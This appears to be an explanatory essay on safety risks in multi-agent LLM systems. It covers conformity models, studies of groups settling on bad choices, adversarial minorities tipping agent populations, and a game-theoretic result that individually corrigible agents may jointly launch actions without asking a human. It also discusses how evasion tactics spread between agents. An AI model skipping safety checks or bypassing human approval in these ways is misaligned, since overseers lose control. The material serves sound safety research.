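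Researchers pick a pattern such as collusion and write down the rules and conditions they think produce it. They build a population of agents with those rules and conditions and see whether the pattern appears. If it does, they change one condition at a time to find out which ones matter, and test ways to prevent the pattern. Then they compare their results with records from real systems. The economist Thomas Schelling used similar reasoning in 1971 to show that mild preferences about one's neighbours can produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods.

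Such measurements are useful for safety work mainly because engineers choose many of these conditions when they design a system. If an engineer learns that a cascade happens only when agents can see one another's votes, they can hide the votes to prevent it.

As with the simulated ant bridges, though, reproducing a pattern in a simulation shows that certain conditions are enough to produce it, not that they cause it in a real system. Agents might all skip a safety check because they copy one another, or because an update made the check much slower. *Agentic Microphysics* accepts this point and requires a good account to identify the process behind the pattern and be supported by real cases.

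The order in which a platform shows items can affect whether agents herd. In the news-feed experiment, each agent saw the items in its own random order, so a preference for the top of the list would have scattered the agents' choices across the feed. If everyone saw the same ranking, the same preference would produce a herd. If likes also moved items up the ranking, the top items would get more likes and stay at the top, creating positive feedback.

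Ferrarotti and colleagues propose an interactionist paradigm, which starts from an old debate in psychology about whether people's behaviour comes mainly from their character or from their situation. They want researchers to study the two together in AI agents. Suppose that model A skips a safety check 10% of the time, whatever other agents do. Model B skips it 10% of the time when alone and 60% of the time when other agents skip it. The models look identical when tested alone, and a group test that used only model A would suggest that groups are harmless. A researcher has to test both models, alone and in a group, to find the problem.

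The proposal also includes using information theory to track how knowledge and behaviour spread, and causal inference to tell causes from coincidences. Ferrarotti and colleagues consider causal inference essential but say that interaction makes it much harder, because a treatment given to one agent also affects others. This problem is called interference.

For example, a researcher might tell half of the 200 agents always to run the safety check. The other half would see more colleagues running it and would skip it less often. This would narrow the difference between the two halves, so the experiment would underestimate the instruction's effect. Researchers usually solve this by assigning the instruction to whole populations at random, say to 20 out of 40. That gives a fair comparison, but the researcher has to run 8,000 agents to get only 40 observations.

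### Can LLM agents behave like a swarm?

Some researchers take a swarm that scientists already understand and replace its members with LLM agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) reports two experiments of this kind in NetLogo, a program for simulating large numbers of simple agents.

In the first, LLM-guided ants gathered food about as fast as NetLogo's standard ants, but only when the researchers wrote their instructions very carefully. Mixed colonies did better than colonies with only one kind of ant. In the second, LLM-guided birds formed flocks by keeping their distance from neighbours, matching their direction and staying close to the group. They sometimes took longer than the standard birds to settle on a common direction and tended to fly slightly nearer the edge of the flock.

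These experiments show that an LLM can follow a swarm's rules when the prompt states them explicitly. They provide much less evidence about whether LLM agents would find a workable rule on their own.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, came closer to testing that. Their benchmark, SwarmBench, has five tasks on a two-dimensional grid: catching prey, synchronising behaviour, bringing food to a nest, moving as a flock, and pushing a large obstacle away from an exit. In the main tests, each agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it and could send short anonymous messages to agents nearby. By default, it kept only its last five observations. The team tested each of 13 models five times on each task, without giving them any practice.

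No model was best at every task. Scores were generally highest for flocking, and only OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero at moving the obstacle. Some agents crowded together and blocked one another. Others forgot where the nest was, or formed a small cluster and shared information only within it.

The effect of group size depended on the task. Sixteen agents pushed an obstacle better than eight, and groups of 12 were best at catching prey, but extra foragers seem to have got in one another's way. Widening the agents' view from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 squares helped on most tasks, while widening it again to 7 × 7 added little and made them slightly worse at moving the obstacle. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, and each task was run only five times.

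Ruan and colleagues also trained a program to predict each agent's next action from what it could see and the messages it had received. On several tasks, the messages predicted the action better than what the agent could see, yet their content was only weakly related to the group's performance. The agents may have acted on the messages but gained little from them. Alternatively, since neighbouring agents often face the same obstacle, a message such as "blocked to the north" could predict the receiver's next move even if the receiver ignored it. Researchers could settle this by replacing some messages and checking whether the receivers act differently.

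A more basic objection is that "LLM swarm" stretches a concept developed for simple units that need little computation and respond to their immediate surroundings. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) raises this question in its subtitle, "a new frontier or a conceptual stretch". In its LLM version of a flocking simulation, every bird needs three prompts per update, one for each rule. A hundred birds would need 300,000 prompts for a thousand updates, which an ordinary flocking program can compute in seconds with simple arithmetic. In its ant simulation, an LLM agent doesn't correspond to an ant. Separate agents choose the path, lay the scent and make the scent evaporate, and evaporation is part of the environment.

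*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes swarm agents as many simple agents whose collective behaviour emerges at a scale beyond their own reasoning. LLM agents are not simple, and many can look up information from far outside their neighbourhood, so the objection to the word "swarm" is correct.

The objection is weaker against the measurements, which require only that an agent's response rule be stable enough to measure. A complicated agent can have such a rule, but researchers have to check that an LLM agent's rule is stable.

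### Information that only the group carries

Agents can respond to one another and still be only a collection of individuals. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information, which is information about an outcome that is available only from several agents taken together. This differs from unique information, which just one agent carries, and redundant information, which several agents each carry.

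Take two agents that must both approve a payment. Each approves half the time, independently of the other, so one payment in four goes through. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about the payment is

*−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.8113 bits*

Anyone who knows both decisions knows what happens to the payment, so the pair carries all 0.8113 bits.

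Now suppose someone knows only the first agent's decision. If that agent rejected the payment, the outcome is certain. If it approved, the outcome depends on the other agent's decision, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, down from 0.8113 bits, so one agent's decision provides 0.3113 bits of information about the outcome.

To find the synergy, Riedl and Rosas look for the most useful fact about the pair that reveals nothing about either agent individually. In this case, that fact is whether the two agree. The payment fails if they disagree and has an even chance of going through if they agree, because they may have both approved or both rejected it. Half a bit of uncertainty remains on average, so the synergy is 0.8113 − 0.5 = 0.3113 bits, or 38% of the total.

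Another common definition gives a different result because it counts the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions as redundant. Here each agent contributes 0.3113 bits, so all 0.3113 bits count as redundant and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy. Researchers should therefore check that a claim that a group is emergent holds under more than one definition.

For agents that act over many rounds, one test is whether the state of the whole group predicts its future better than the individual agents do. If *V* is the state of the group, *Xₖ* is the state of agent *k*, and *I* is the information that one quantity provides about another, the score is

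*Ψ = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)*

A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive. Suppose the group's state provides 0.8 bits about the next round, and each of its ten agents provides the same 0.2 bits. The formula subtracts those 0.2 bits ten times, giving a score of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which could hide real synergy.

Riedl applied this test to the guessing game, where the group's state was the gap between its total and the target. About 3.5% of the groups had a score significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce. But the combined results for all the groups were highly significant, so it is hard to say how common synergy was.

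All the agents in a game also received the same feedback every round, so their choices could have been correlated without the agents adapting to one another. Riedl tried to correct for this, but in one analysis of pairs of agents, the choice of correction reversed the result. After a simple correction for trends over time, there was synergy with the plain and personality prompts but not with the advice to think about others. After a stricter comparison with simulated players that never coordinate, only the groups with that advice showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably trusts the stricter comparison, but an effect that depends this much on the correction needs replication.

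Prompts can produce synergy even between agents that have no contact. Suppose a script writes the prompts for two agents and assigns each of them to one of two work queues. Each day, it picks a queue at random for the first agent. It sends the second agent to the same queue on even days and to the other queue on odd days. Knowing one agent's queue doesn't help you tell whether the day is odd or even, but knowing both is enough to be certain. The two queues therefore have one bit of synergy about the day, all of which comes from the script.

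To test whether interaction between agents explains their synergy, researchers can keep the prompts the same and block all communication between the agents. They can also assemble artificial groups from agents that received the same prompts in separate runs. If the synergy remains, interaction does not explain it.

Small samples are also a problem. Ten agents that can each be in two states have 1,024 possible joint states, and a run of 20 rounds can visit at most 2% of them. Riedl and Rosas warn that sparse data make synergy look larger than it is. Researchers often analyse pairs of agents for this reason, but this can miss effects that need three or more agents.

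### When a group counts as one agent

The two agents that approve payments have synergy, but the pair may not have a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a single agent with a goal if treating it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts its behaviour, including how it behaves after someone intervenes.

To apply the definition, a researcher builds one causal model of all the members and a simpler one that replaces them with a single agent. The researcher then specifies which change in the simpler model corresponds to each change in the detailed one, and checks whether both models give the same results.

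Their first example is the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective. But if a different action starts to bring more reward, the critic's estimates change and the actor's choice follows. Together, the two parts behave like one agent that maximises reward.

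The researchers also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that ignored the change.

| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
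|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The result for the median vote is the most informative. The row for honest reporting mostly confirms that the method works, because the mathematics already guarantees that each country acts like a single agent in that case. The failure in the last row is ambiguous, because a country under a random dictator consistently pursues one person's goal, but that goal changes with every draw and the model can't predict who will be drawn.

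Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as an agent if its supposed goal is loose enough. A rock behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. They therefore distinguish trivial agents from those whose behaviour changes with circumstances.

Even agents that share a goal may not act as a single agent would. Suppose two agents each receive 2 points if both choose B, 1 point if both choose A, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing A, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would pick B, so treating the pair as one agent would predict the wrong outcome if they stay at A.

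The paper's models also describe groups at equilibrium, where no member would gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. They don't cover the period when agents are still adapting, and some groups of learning agents never reach equilibrium.

A shared prompt can also make agents that never interact look like a single agent. Suppose ten agents in ten separate warehouses are each instructed to cut the company's costs. If each does this well, treating them as a single cost-cutting agent predicts their behaviour perfectly, so they satisfy the definition without ever having been in contact. Counting them as one agent is right for some purposes, since the company's costs fall whether or not they communicate, but it would mislead an engineer who hopes to stop them by cutting their communications. To find out whether the agents work together, the engineer could switch one off, give the others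 access to its warehouse, and see whether they take over its work.

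## Predicting when a group settles on a bad choice

In the last example, about half of the 200 software agents end up skipping the safety check, however many skip it at first. Even if 90% skip it one day, the share drifts back to 50%. If agents copy one another more strongly, the group may have two resting points, one good and one bad, and where it ends up depends on its history. A short model borrowed from physics predicts when this will happen.

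### The conformity model

Suppose agents repeatedly choose between a good option and a bad one, and each agent can see what all the others currently choose. Let the majority margin, *m*, be the share choosing the good option minus the share choosing the bad one, so *m* is 0.8 if 90% choose the good option and −0.8 if 90% choose the bad one.

Two numbers describe how an agent responds. Its own preference, *h*, is how strongly it leans toward the good option when the group gives it no majority to follow. Its conformity strength, *b*, is how strongly its choice shifts toward the majority it sees. The chance that it chooses well is

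*P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(bm + h)))*

If *b* is zero, the agent ignores the group. If everyone else has chosen badly, *m* is −1, and the agent will probably choose badly too unless *h* is larger than *b*.

The group comes to rest when the agents' choices reproduce the majority that they are responding to. In terms of the margin, this means

*m = tanh(bm + h)*

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with any magnetic field from outside.

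With the invented values *b* = 3 and *h* = 1, an isolated agent chooses well about 88% of the time. The table shows what happens when the agent sees a group.

| Share of the group choosing badly | Chance that an agent then chooses badly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 98% | 98% |

If 70% of a large group choose badly and everyone then chooses again repeatedly, the share choosing badly falls to 60%, then 31%, then about 1%. If 80% choose badly at first, the share rises to 83%, then 88%, then 93%, and settles at about 98%. The tipping point is just over 76%. So agents that choose well 88% of the time on their own can almost all stay with the bad option as a group.

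A finite group won't stay at the bad resting point forever. In a group of 50, about one agent there chooses well at any moment, and the group escapes if a dozen happen to do so at once. This is very unlikely, and becomes less likely as the group grows. Physicists call such a state metastable.

Whether the bad resting point exists at all depends on *b* and *h* together. Solving the equation for the point where it disappears shows how reliable an isolated agent has to be before its group always recovers:

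| Conformity strength | How often an isolated agent must choose well |
|---|---|
| 1 | just over 50% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 99% |

A change that makes each agent more reliable can therefore still make the group easier to trap in a bad choice if it also makes the agents more conformist.

To bring a group back from a bad choice, someone has to push it towards the good option as well as remove the agents that tipped it. For 50 of the agents from the example, all choosing well, the model predicts that adding 40 agents that always choose the bad option is enough to tip the group. If someone then removes those 40, the original 50 stay on the bad option, because each of them still sees 49 others, nearly all of whom have chosen badly.

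In this example, three agents committed to the good option would be enough to tip the group back, because the agents already prefer that option. If they had no preference, tipping the group in either direction would take 17 committed agents. But an operator who has removed the attackers and found that each remaining agent behaves well alone may not realise that the group still needs to be tipped back.

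### The evidence from opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of this model in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They used nine LLMs, including Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and several Qwen models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing opinions, nearly all political, with a few exceptions such as "pizza" versus "pasta".

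In the main experiments, 50 copies of one model each held one of two opinions. The program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and could not see its own previous opinion.

The S-shaped curve fitted almost every combination of model and opinion pair. (The paper defines the preference slightly differently, so *h* here equals its bias term multiplied by *b*.) The fit is informative because other curves were possible. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, mentions work in which LLM agents behaved like the voter model, where an agent copies a single peer. In the basic voter model, a group drifts to agreement by chance and has no tipping point.

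On the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups moved to self-identification and others to biological sex classification. When 90% started there, nearly every group stayed. On "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always moved to renewables, even when a large majority started on fossil fuels. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents, which conform less, did not get stuck on the gender pair either.

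The team then calculated which combinations should have a second resting point. These included more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the calculation, the team took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the opinion that the model disfavoured. The predicted boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that opinion from those whose groups recovered.

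They also tried adding committed agents and then removing them. On the gender pair, 35 committed agents tipped a group of 50, which did not switch back after they left. On energy, 225 committed agents shifted a group of 50 only while they were present. A strong enough preference did protect the group, which supports the view that aligning individual models better would help.

De Marzo and colleagues say that in some cases adversaries making up less than 10% of a population can tip it. Their equation suggests that if the agents start in agreement and don't already lean toward the adversaries' opinion, so few adversaries can succeed only when *b* is below about 1.5. At that strength, the change will last only if isolated agents choose the original option less than about 60% of the time. So a small minority can tip a group that has only a weak preference or already leans its way, but it takes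 many more adversaries to tip a group that strongly prefers the original option.

However, the agents respond to the majority they see, which may differ from the real one. If 10% of the agents post ten times as often as everyone else, they write more than half of the messages. An agent that counts messages instead of authors would mistake them for the majority.

In this study, a group is "misaligned" if it settles on the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even split. People disagree about many of these opinions, and some choices, such as pasta over pizza, harm nobody. The experiments show that a group can get stuck on an opinion that goes against its members' own leaning, but they don't show whether that leaning was good.

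The fitted *h* comes from agents' answers when they are shown a list of other agents' opinions, and an agent might answer differently without the list. Anyone applying the model to a safety decision should measure answers both with and without it.

### Meaningless choices in groups of up to 1,000

Conformity is often useful. For example, it makes sense to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, even when neither side is inherently better. An earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), used choices like this between labels such as "Opinion A" and "Opinion B". The agents have no reason to prefer either label, so *h* drops out and only conformity strength matters.

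In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Agents running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved toward agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed, about ten updates per agent.

The model explains why complete agreement is harder for large groups. In a group that already agrees, each agent has a chance of roughly *e^(−2b)* of dissenting at its next update. A group of *N* agents therefore has about *N* × *e^(−2b)* dissenters at any moment, which is less than one only when *b* is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*. Complete agreement requires a *b* of about 2 in a group of 50 and about 3.5 in a group of 1,000.

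For most of the models, *b* also fell as the group grew, which gave each model a critical size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size in the study. When the team started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and split any group that failed to agree, the splitting continued until the groups were small enough to reach agreement.

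The August 2026 reports of 1,000 AI agents agreeing without instructions came from this study, after its publication in *Science Advances*. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, interprets the result cautiously. The agents had no reward for agreeing and nobody told them to cooperate, but there was also no right answer, no private information and nothing at stake. De Marzo described the result to her as one basic ingredient of cooperation, and did not claim that such agents could handle a complex task as a team. The evidence at the largest group size is also thin in places, since the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from one run.

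The 2026 study of opinions found a different effect of size. In three newer models, conformity strength stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the agents' own preference weakened. If that holds more widely, large groups are somewhat easier to trap in a bad choice than small ones. The two studies differed in both the models and the kind of choice, and either could explain the conflicting results. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that collective bias changes non-linearly with group size, which is another reason to test several sizes.

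### Naming conventions and committed minorities

In those experiments each agent saw the whole group, but real agents often deal with one partner at a time and remember what happened. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies this situation with a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and its instructions never mention that it belongs to a population.

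Each group of 24 agents settled on a single letter. This took at most about 15 rounds per agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, and longer with Llama 2. Groups of 200 agreed at a similar speed.

More surprisingly, some letters won more often than others. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents favoured certain letters even though individual agents showed no significant preference for any of the ten on their first move. The researchers found the cause by studying a simpler game with two letters, such as M and Q.

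After one round, an agent that had matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. Both letters still did equally well. By the third round, though, agents responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. In one case, agents chose M 85% of the time after one history, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the swapped version. M therefore produced more matches, which made it still more popular. A test of only the agents' first moves would have shown no bias.

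Next the team took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents, which always used the other one. Theoretical work had put the minority needed to overturn a convention at 10% to 40% of a population, and an experiment with people had found about 25%. Among the AI agents the figure varied, and it was larger when the group tended to favour the letter being overturned. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents, which in the conformity model means that this letter had no resting point.

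Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual outcome. They also argued that agreement was trivial, because agents stick with the last letter that worked. In response, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models whether the instructions described a game against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. They also pointed out that if each pair kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would keep different letters and the population would never agree.

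The reply is persuasive about the biases and the reversals, which no textbook account of the game would predict for a particular letter and model. It is less persuasive about agreement itself, because agents that keep what works and drop what fails have a good chance of converging anyway. Where the behaviour comes from matters less for safety than for social science, since agents still conform even if they do so because they have read about conformity.

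### When one member has the decisive fact

A group can also choose badly because the information it needs is scattered among its members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in Anna's favour, and each also knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Together they know four points for Ben and three for Anna, but each sees three for Anna and only one for Ben. If the points matter equally, the group should choose Ben, but it will only if its members share what they alone know.

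Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind with groups of four agents choosing between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. Each model took part in 400 discussions, followed by a vote. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other Claude models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

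Most of these groups did worse than chance because the facts that all members shared pointed to the wrong option. The single agent did much better, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the models weren't capable enough to judge the evidence.

Two failures could produce this result. A member may never mention its fact because the others already seem to agree, or it may mention the fact and the others may still vote with the apparent majority. The conformity model suits the second failure but explains little about the first, in which the agents might respond well to the evidence if they received it. An engineer who finds a low score should read the discussions and count how often the decisive facts came up before deciding what to fix.

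Mythos 5's result is encouraging because it suggests that more capable models can do much better at this. It is compatible with the finding that more capable models conform more, because the models in that finding had nothing to go on except the majority's choice. Following the majority is reasonable in that situation, and a model that does so can still give way to a good argument.

### Do the results carry over to working agents?

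The experiments differ widely in what was at stake and what the agents could do. The clearest moral case is *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), in which groups of three agents discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected in private. The groups were more utilitarian than single agents, meaning more willing to accept harm to one person for a greater overall benefit.

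| Study | What the agents chose | Memory or discussion |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues (2024) | Arbitrary labels | Neither |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Arbitrary letters | Memory of five rounds |
| De Marzo and colleagues (2026) | Mostly political opinions | Neither |
| Anthropic | Practical decisions with a better option | Discussion |
| *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* | Moral dilemmas | Discussion |

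The precise predictions about tipping points come from experiments in which agents only named a label or an opinion. Experiments in which agents had arguments to consider and one answer was better show that groups can go wrong, but they don't test the equation. No study in the table shows agents taking a plainly harmful action, such as deleting someone's files, because most of their peers had done so. A model with a strong enough bias against the action would resist the majority, as Gemma did on energy, but researchers would have to measure the strength of that bias separately.

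Memory probably slows these shifts more than it prevents them. The agents in the opinion experiments couldn't see their own previous choice, which may have made them easier to sway. An agent that remembers its last choice and gives it some weight will hold out longer against a bad majority if that choice was good, but will take longer to recover if it was bad. The agents in the naming game had memories, and committed minorities could still overturn their conventions.

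Tools should help when an agent can use them to check the answer, which raises *h* in the model. If *b* is 3, the group always recovers once its members would make the good choice more than 93% of the time on their own. This assumes that each agent runs the check. The tool doesn't help if every agent trusts that another has run it. Agents also can't use a tool to check which of two political opinions to support.

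Arguments are harder to fit into the model, because they change *h* during the discussion. A good argument from a single agent might stop a group from getting stuck on a bad choice when exchanging votes alone would not, and a confident but mistaken argument might cause a group to get stuck when it otherwise wouldn't. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that perceived expertise, dominant speakers and persuasive rhetoric can all lead groups of LLMs to wrong decisions.

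It would be convenient if asking agents to think harder solved the problem. According to *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), general instructions to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, don't reliably help models tell good corrections from bad ones. The study also found that models that started with different wrong answers tended to converge on the same wrong answer after seeing their peers. This makes a group's agreement look more reassuring than it is. (Copies of one model can also agree without influencing one another at all.)

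Training or instructing agents to be more stubborn has a drawback too, because they then reject more correct answers from their peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) had models answer a question alone and then told them that several peers all disagreed. It scored six countermeasures on how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it accepted its peers' correct answer when its own was wrong. All six lay on one downward-sloping line, so countermeasures that did better on one score did worse on the other.

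Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that changing an answer does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so filtering out only the harmful changes requires knowing whether the original answer was right. This requirement limits any fix that relies on the model's own judgement, but not one that brings in new information, such as running the code or looking up the source.

Whether a group settles on a bad choice also depends on which agents can see each other. The conformity model assumes that everyone sees everyone else, whereas most working systems divide agents into teams. In *Issue #83* of the newsletter *Complexity Thoughts*, manlius describes a study in which LLM agents worked together to find the best solution to a mathematical problem. Individual agents made better decisions than the simple particles in a standard search program, but groups of agents tended to agree too early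 on a poor solution. Limiting who communicated with whom preserved more variety and reduced this tendency, but usually slowed the search.

One agent's answer can displace another's even without pressure from a majority. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), agents worked in sequence, and errors persisted after a single message even when the agent receiving it had enough evidence to correct them. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the same as in group conformity. If the cause is different, an estimate of *b* from lists of votes will miss it.

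For now, the model is best suited to groups of similar agents that repeatedly see one another's choices and have little other evidence. Examples might include agents voting on which of several reports to trust, or agents copying one another's settings. For a team that argues, runs tests and divides up its work, the equation is at most a guide to what to check, such as whether the group's final choice depends on its starting point and whether the group recovers when the pressure stops.

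### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Groups can also lose a safety property even when their members don't copy each other. An AI agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

They build on an older model in which an agent can act, wait for a human to approve or veto the action, or switch itself off. An agent unsure whether its action would help has a reason to wait, because the human may know better. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will act without asking.

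In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. Each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 units of profit and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both.

If the second campaign is not running, the first agent expects a payoff of 0.49 from asking the manager and 0.48 from launching directly, so it asks. If the second agent is going to launch, the first expects −0.18 from asking and −0.10 from launching, so it launches. Asking is worse in this case because the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent believes is bad. The second agent reasons the same way. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without asking.

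The example is borderline, since each agent prefers asking by only 0.01 even when it is alone. An agent with more doubt about its own campaign would have more reason to defer. But the problem can also arise in other cases. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together, however many there are. With a fixed bonus for acting together, this is no longer guaranteed. Given the uncertainty and human error in the example, an agent defers if it expects a gain of at most 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 will ask, but if acting alongside the other agent adds 0.15, it expects 0.55 and stops asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had earlier covered narrower cases, such as one agent defending a system against another.

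An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example that looks more like the conformity trap. Two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act immediately, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so there are again two resting points, and the worse one, where both act, is stable.

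Hiding the agents' choices from one another might free a group that is stuck because of conformity. It would not help here, because each system acts on what it expects the other to do, and secrecy could easily make those expectations worse. A binding rule requiring approval before either system acts would work if each country could verify that the other was following it.

These are mathematical results about idealised agents that calculate expected payoffs, and the paper includes no experiment with LLMs. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two LLM agents linked tasks and a button for requesting approval, then vary only what each agent knows about the other's plans. If agents that normally press the button stop when they learn that the other agent won't wait for approval, that would be evidence that the theory applies to LLM agents.

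## Predicting how errors and tactics spread between agents

In the conformity model, every agent sees the same majority. But a mistake can also start with one agent and spread from agent to agent, long before a majority shares it. Tactics, including ways around a safety restriction, can spread the same way.

Errors and tactics spread mainly through messages that agents send directly to each other and through traces they leave in places that other agents visit, such as shared files or web pages. A message reaches only the agents that the sender contacts, while a trace can reach agents that start work long after the agent that left it has stopped.

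### Counting who passes a message on

The reproduction number is useful for predicting spread by the first route. Suppose an agent that believes a false claim contacts six others before its task ends, and each of them has a 25% chance of accepting the claim and repeating it. The reproduction number is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so one affected agent leads on average to 1.5 more, then 2.25, then about 3.4. If a change to the agents' instructions halves the chance of acceptance to 12.5%, the reproduction number falls to 0.75 and the spread dies out. On average, four agents then come to believe the claim, including the first.

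Even at 1.5, the claim doesn't reach everyone, because more and more of the contacts are with agents that have already accepted it. In a large, well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to contact every other, the final share *z* satisfies

*z = 1 − e^(−1.5z)*

The right-hand side is the chance that an agent accepts the claim from at least one of the agents that contact it. The solution is about 58%. This assumes that each agent repeats the claim for a limited time. If agents save the claim to a permanent file and repeat it in every later task, the claim can eventually reach all of them.

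Even with a reproduction number of 1.5, about a third of false claims die out early because the first few agents happen to convince nobody. An engineer who plants one harmless false claim and sees it disappear has therefore learned little about whether such claims can spread. With three separate attempts, the chance that all of them die out this way is only about 4%.

Very different networks can also have the same average of six contacts per agent. Suppose 95% of agents have three contacts each, and the other 5%, perhaps agents that assign work, have 63 each. A message sent to a random contact then goes to one of these hubs more than half the time. Receivers therefore have an average of 33.5 contacts besides the sender, and with 25% uptake the reproduction number is about 8.4. If every agent had six contacts, it would be 1.25. Halving uptake would stop the spread in that even network but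 leave the reproduction number above four in the network with hubs.

Repeated exposure can influence agents in two ways. If each exposure has an independent 25% chance of success, an agent that hears a claim four times has a 68% chance of accepting it. But some agents may adopt a tactic only when they see at least two others using it. Suppose each agent looks at six random others in every round and uses a tactic only if at least two of them do. If 1% of agents use it at first, the share falls to about 0.15% in the next round. If 10% use it, the share rises to 11%, then 14%, and eventually nearly everyone uses it. The tipping point is just over 8%, so a test that starts with a single agent would never show that the tactic can spread.

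### Agents that must decide whom to believe

Matthew Lutz, the ant researcher who moved to Advai, tested how well information survives a series of conversations. As Carruthers describes it, the experiment resembled the children's game broken telephone. In a group of 8 to 16 agents, one started with the true answer and the rest guessed at random. The agents then talked in pairs, changing partners every round.

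If every agent that knew the answer convinced a new partner each round, 16 agents would all know it after four rounds. Instead, several false versions of the answer soon emerged. Carruthers gives no error rates and does not name the models, so the experiment shows that this failure happens but not how often.

It also leaves two explanations open. The agents may have garbled the true answer when they repeated it. If each retelling keeps a fact intact 95% of the time, the fact is more likely than not to have changed after 14 retellings. Alternatively, the agents may have repeated everything accurately, and some of the original wrong guesses spread in place of the true answer. Lutz could distinguish these explanations by starting the other agents with no answer, since every false version would then have to come from retelling.

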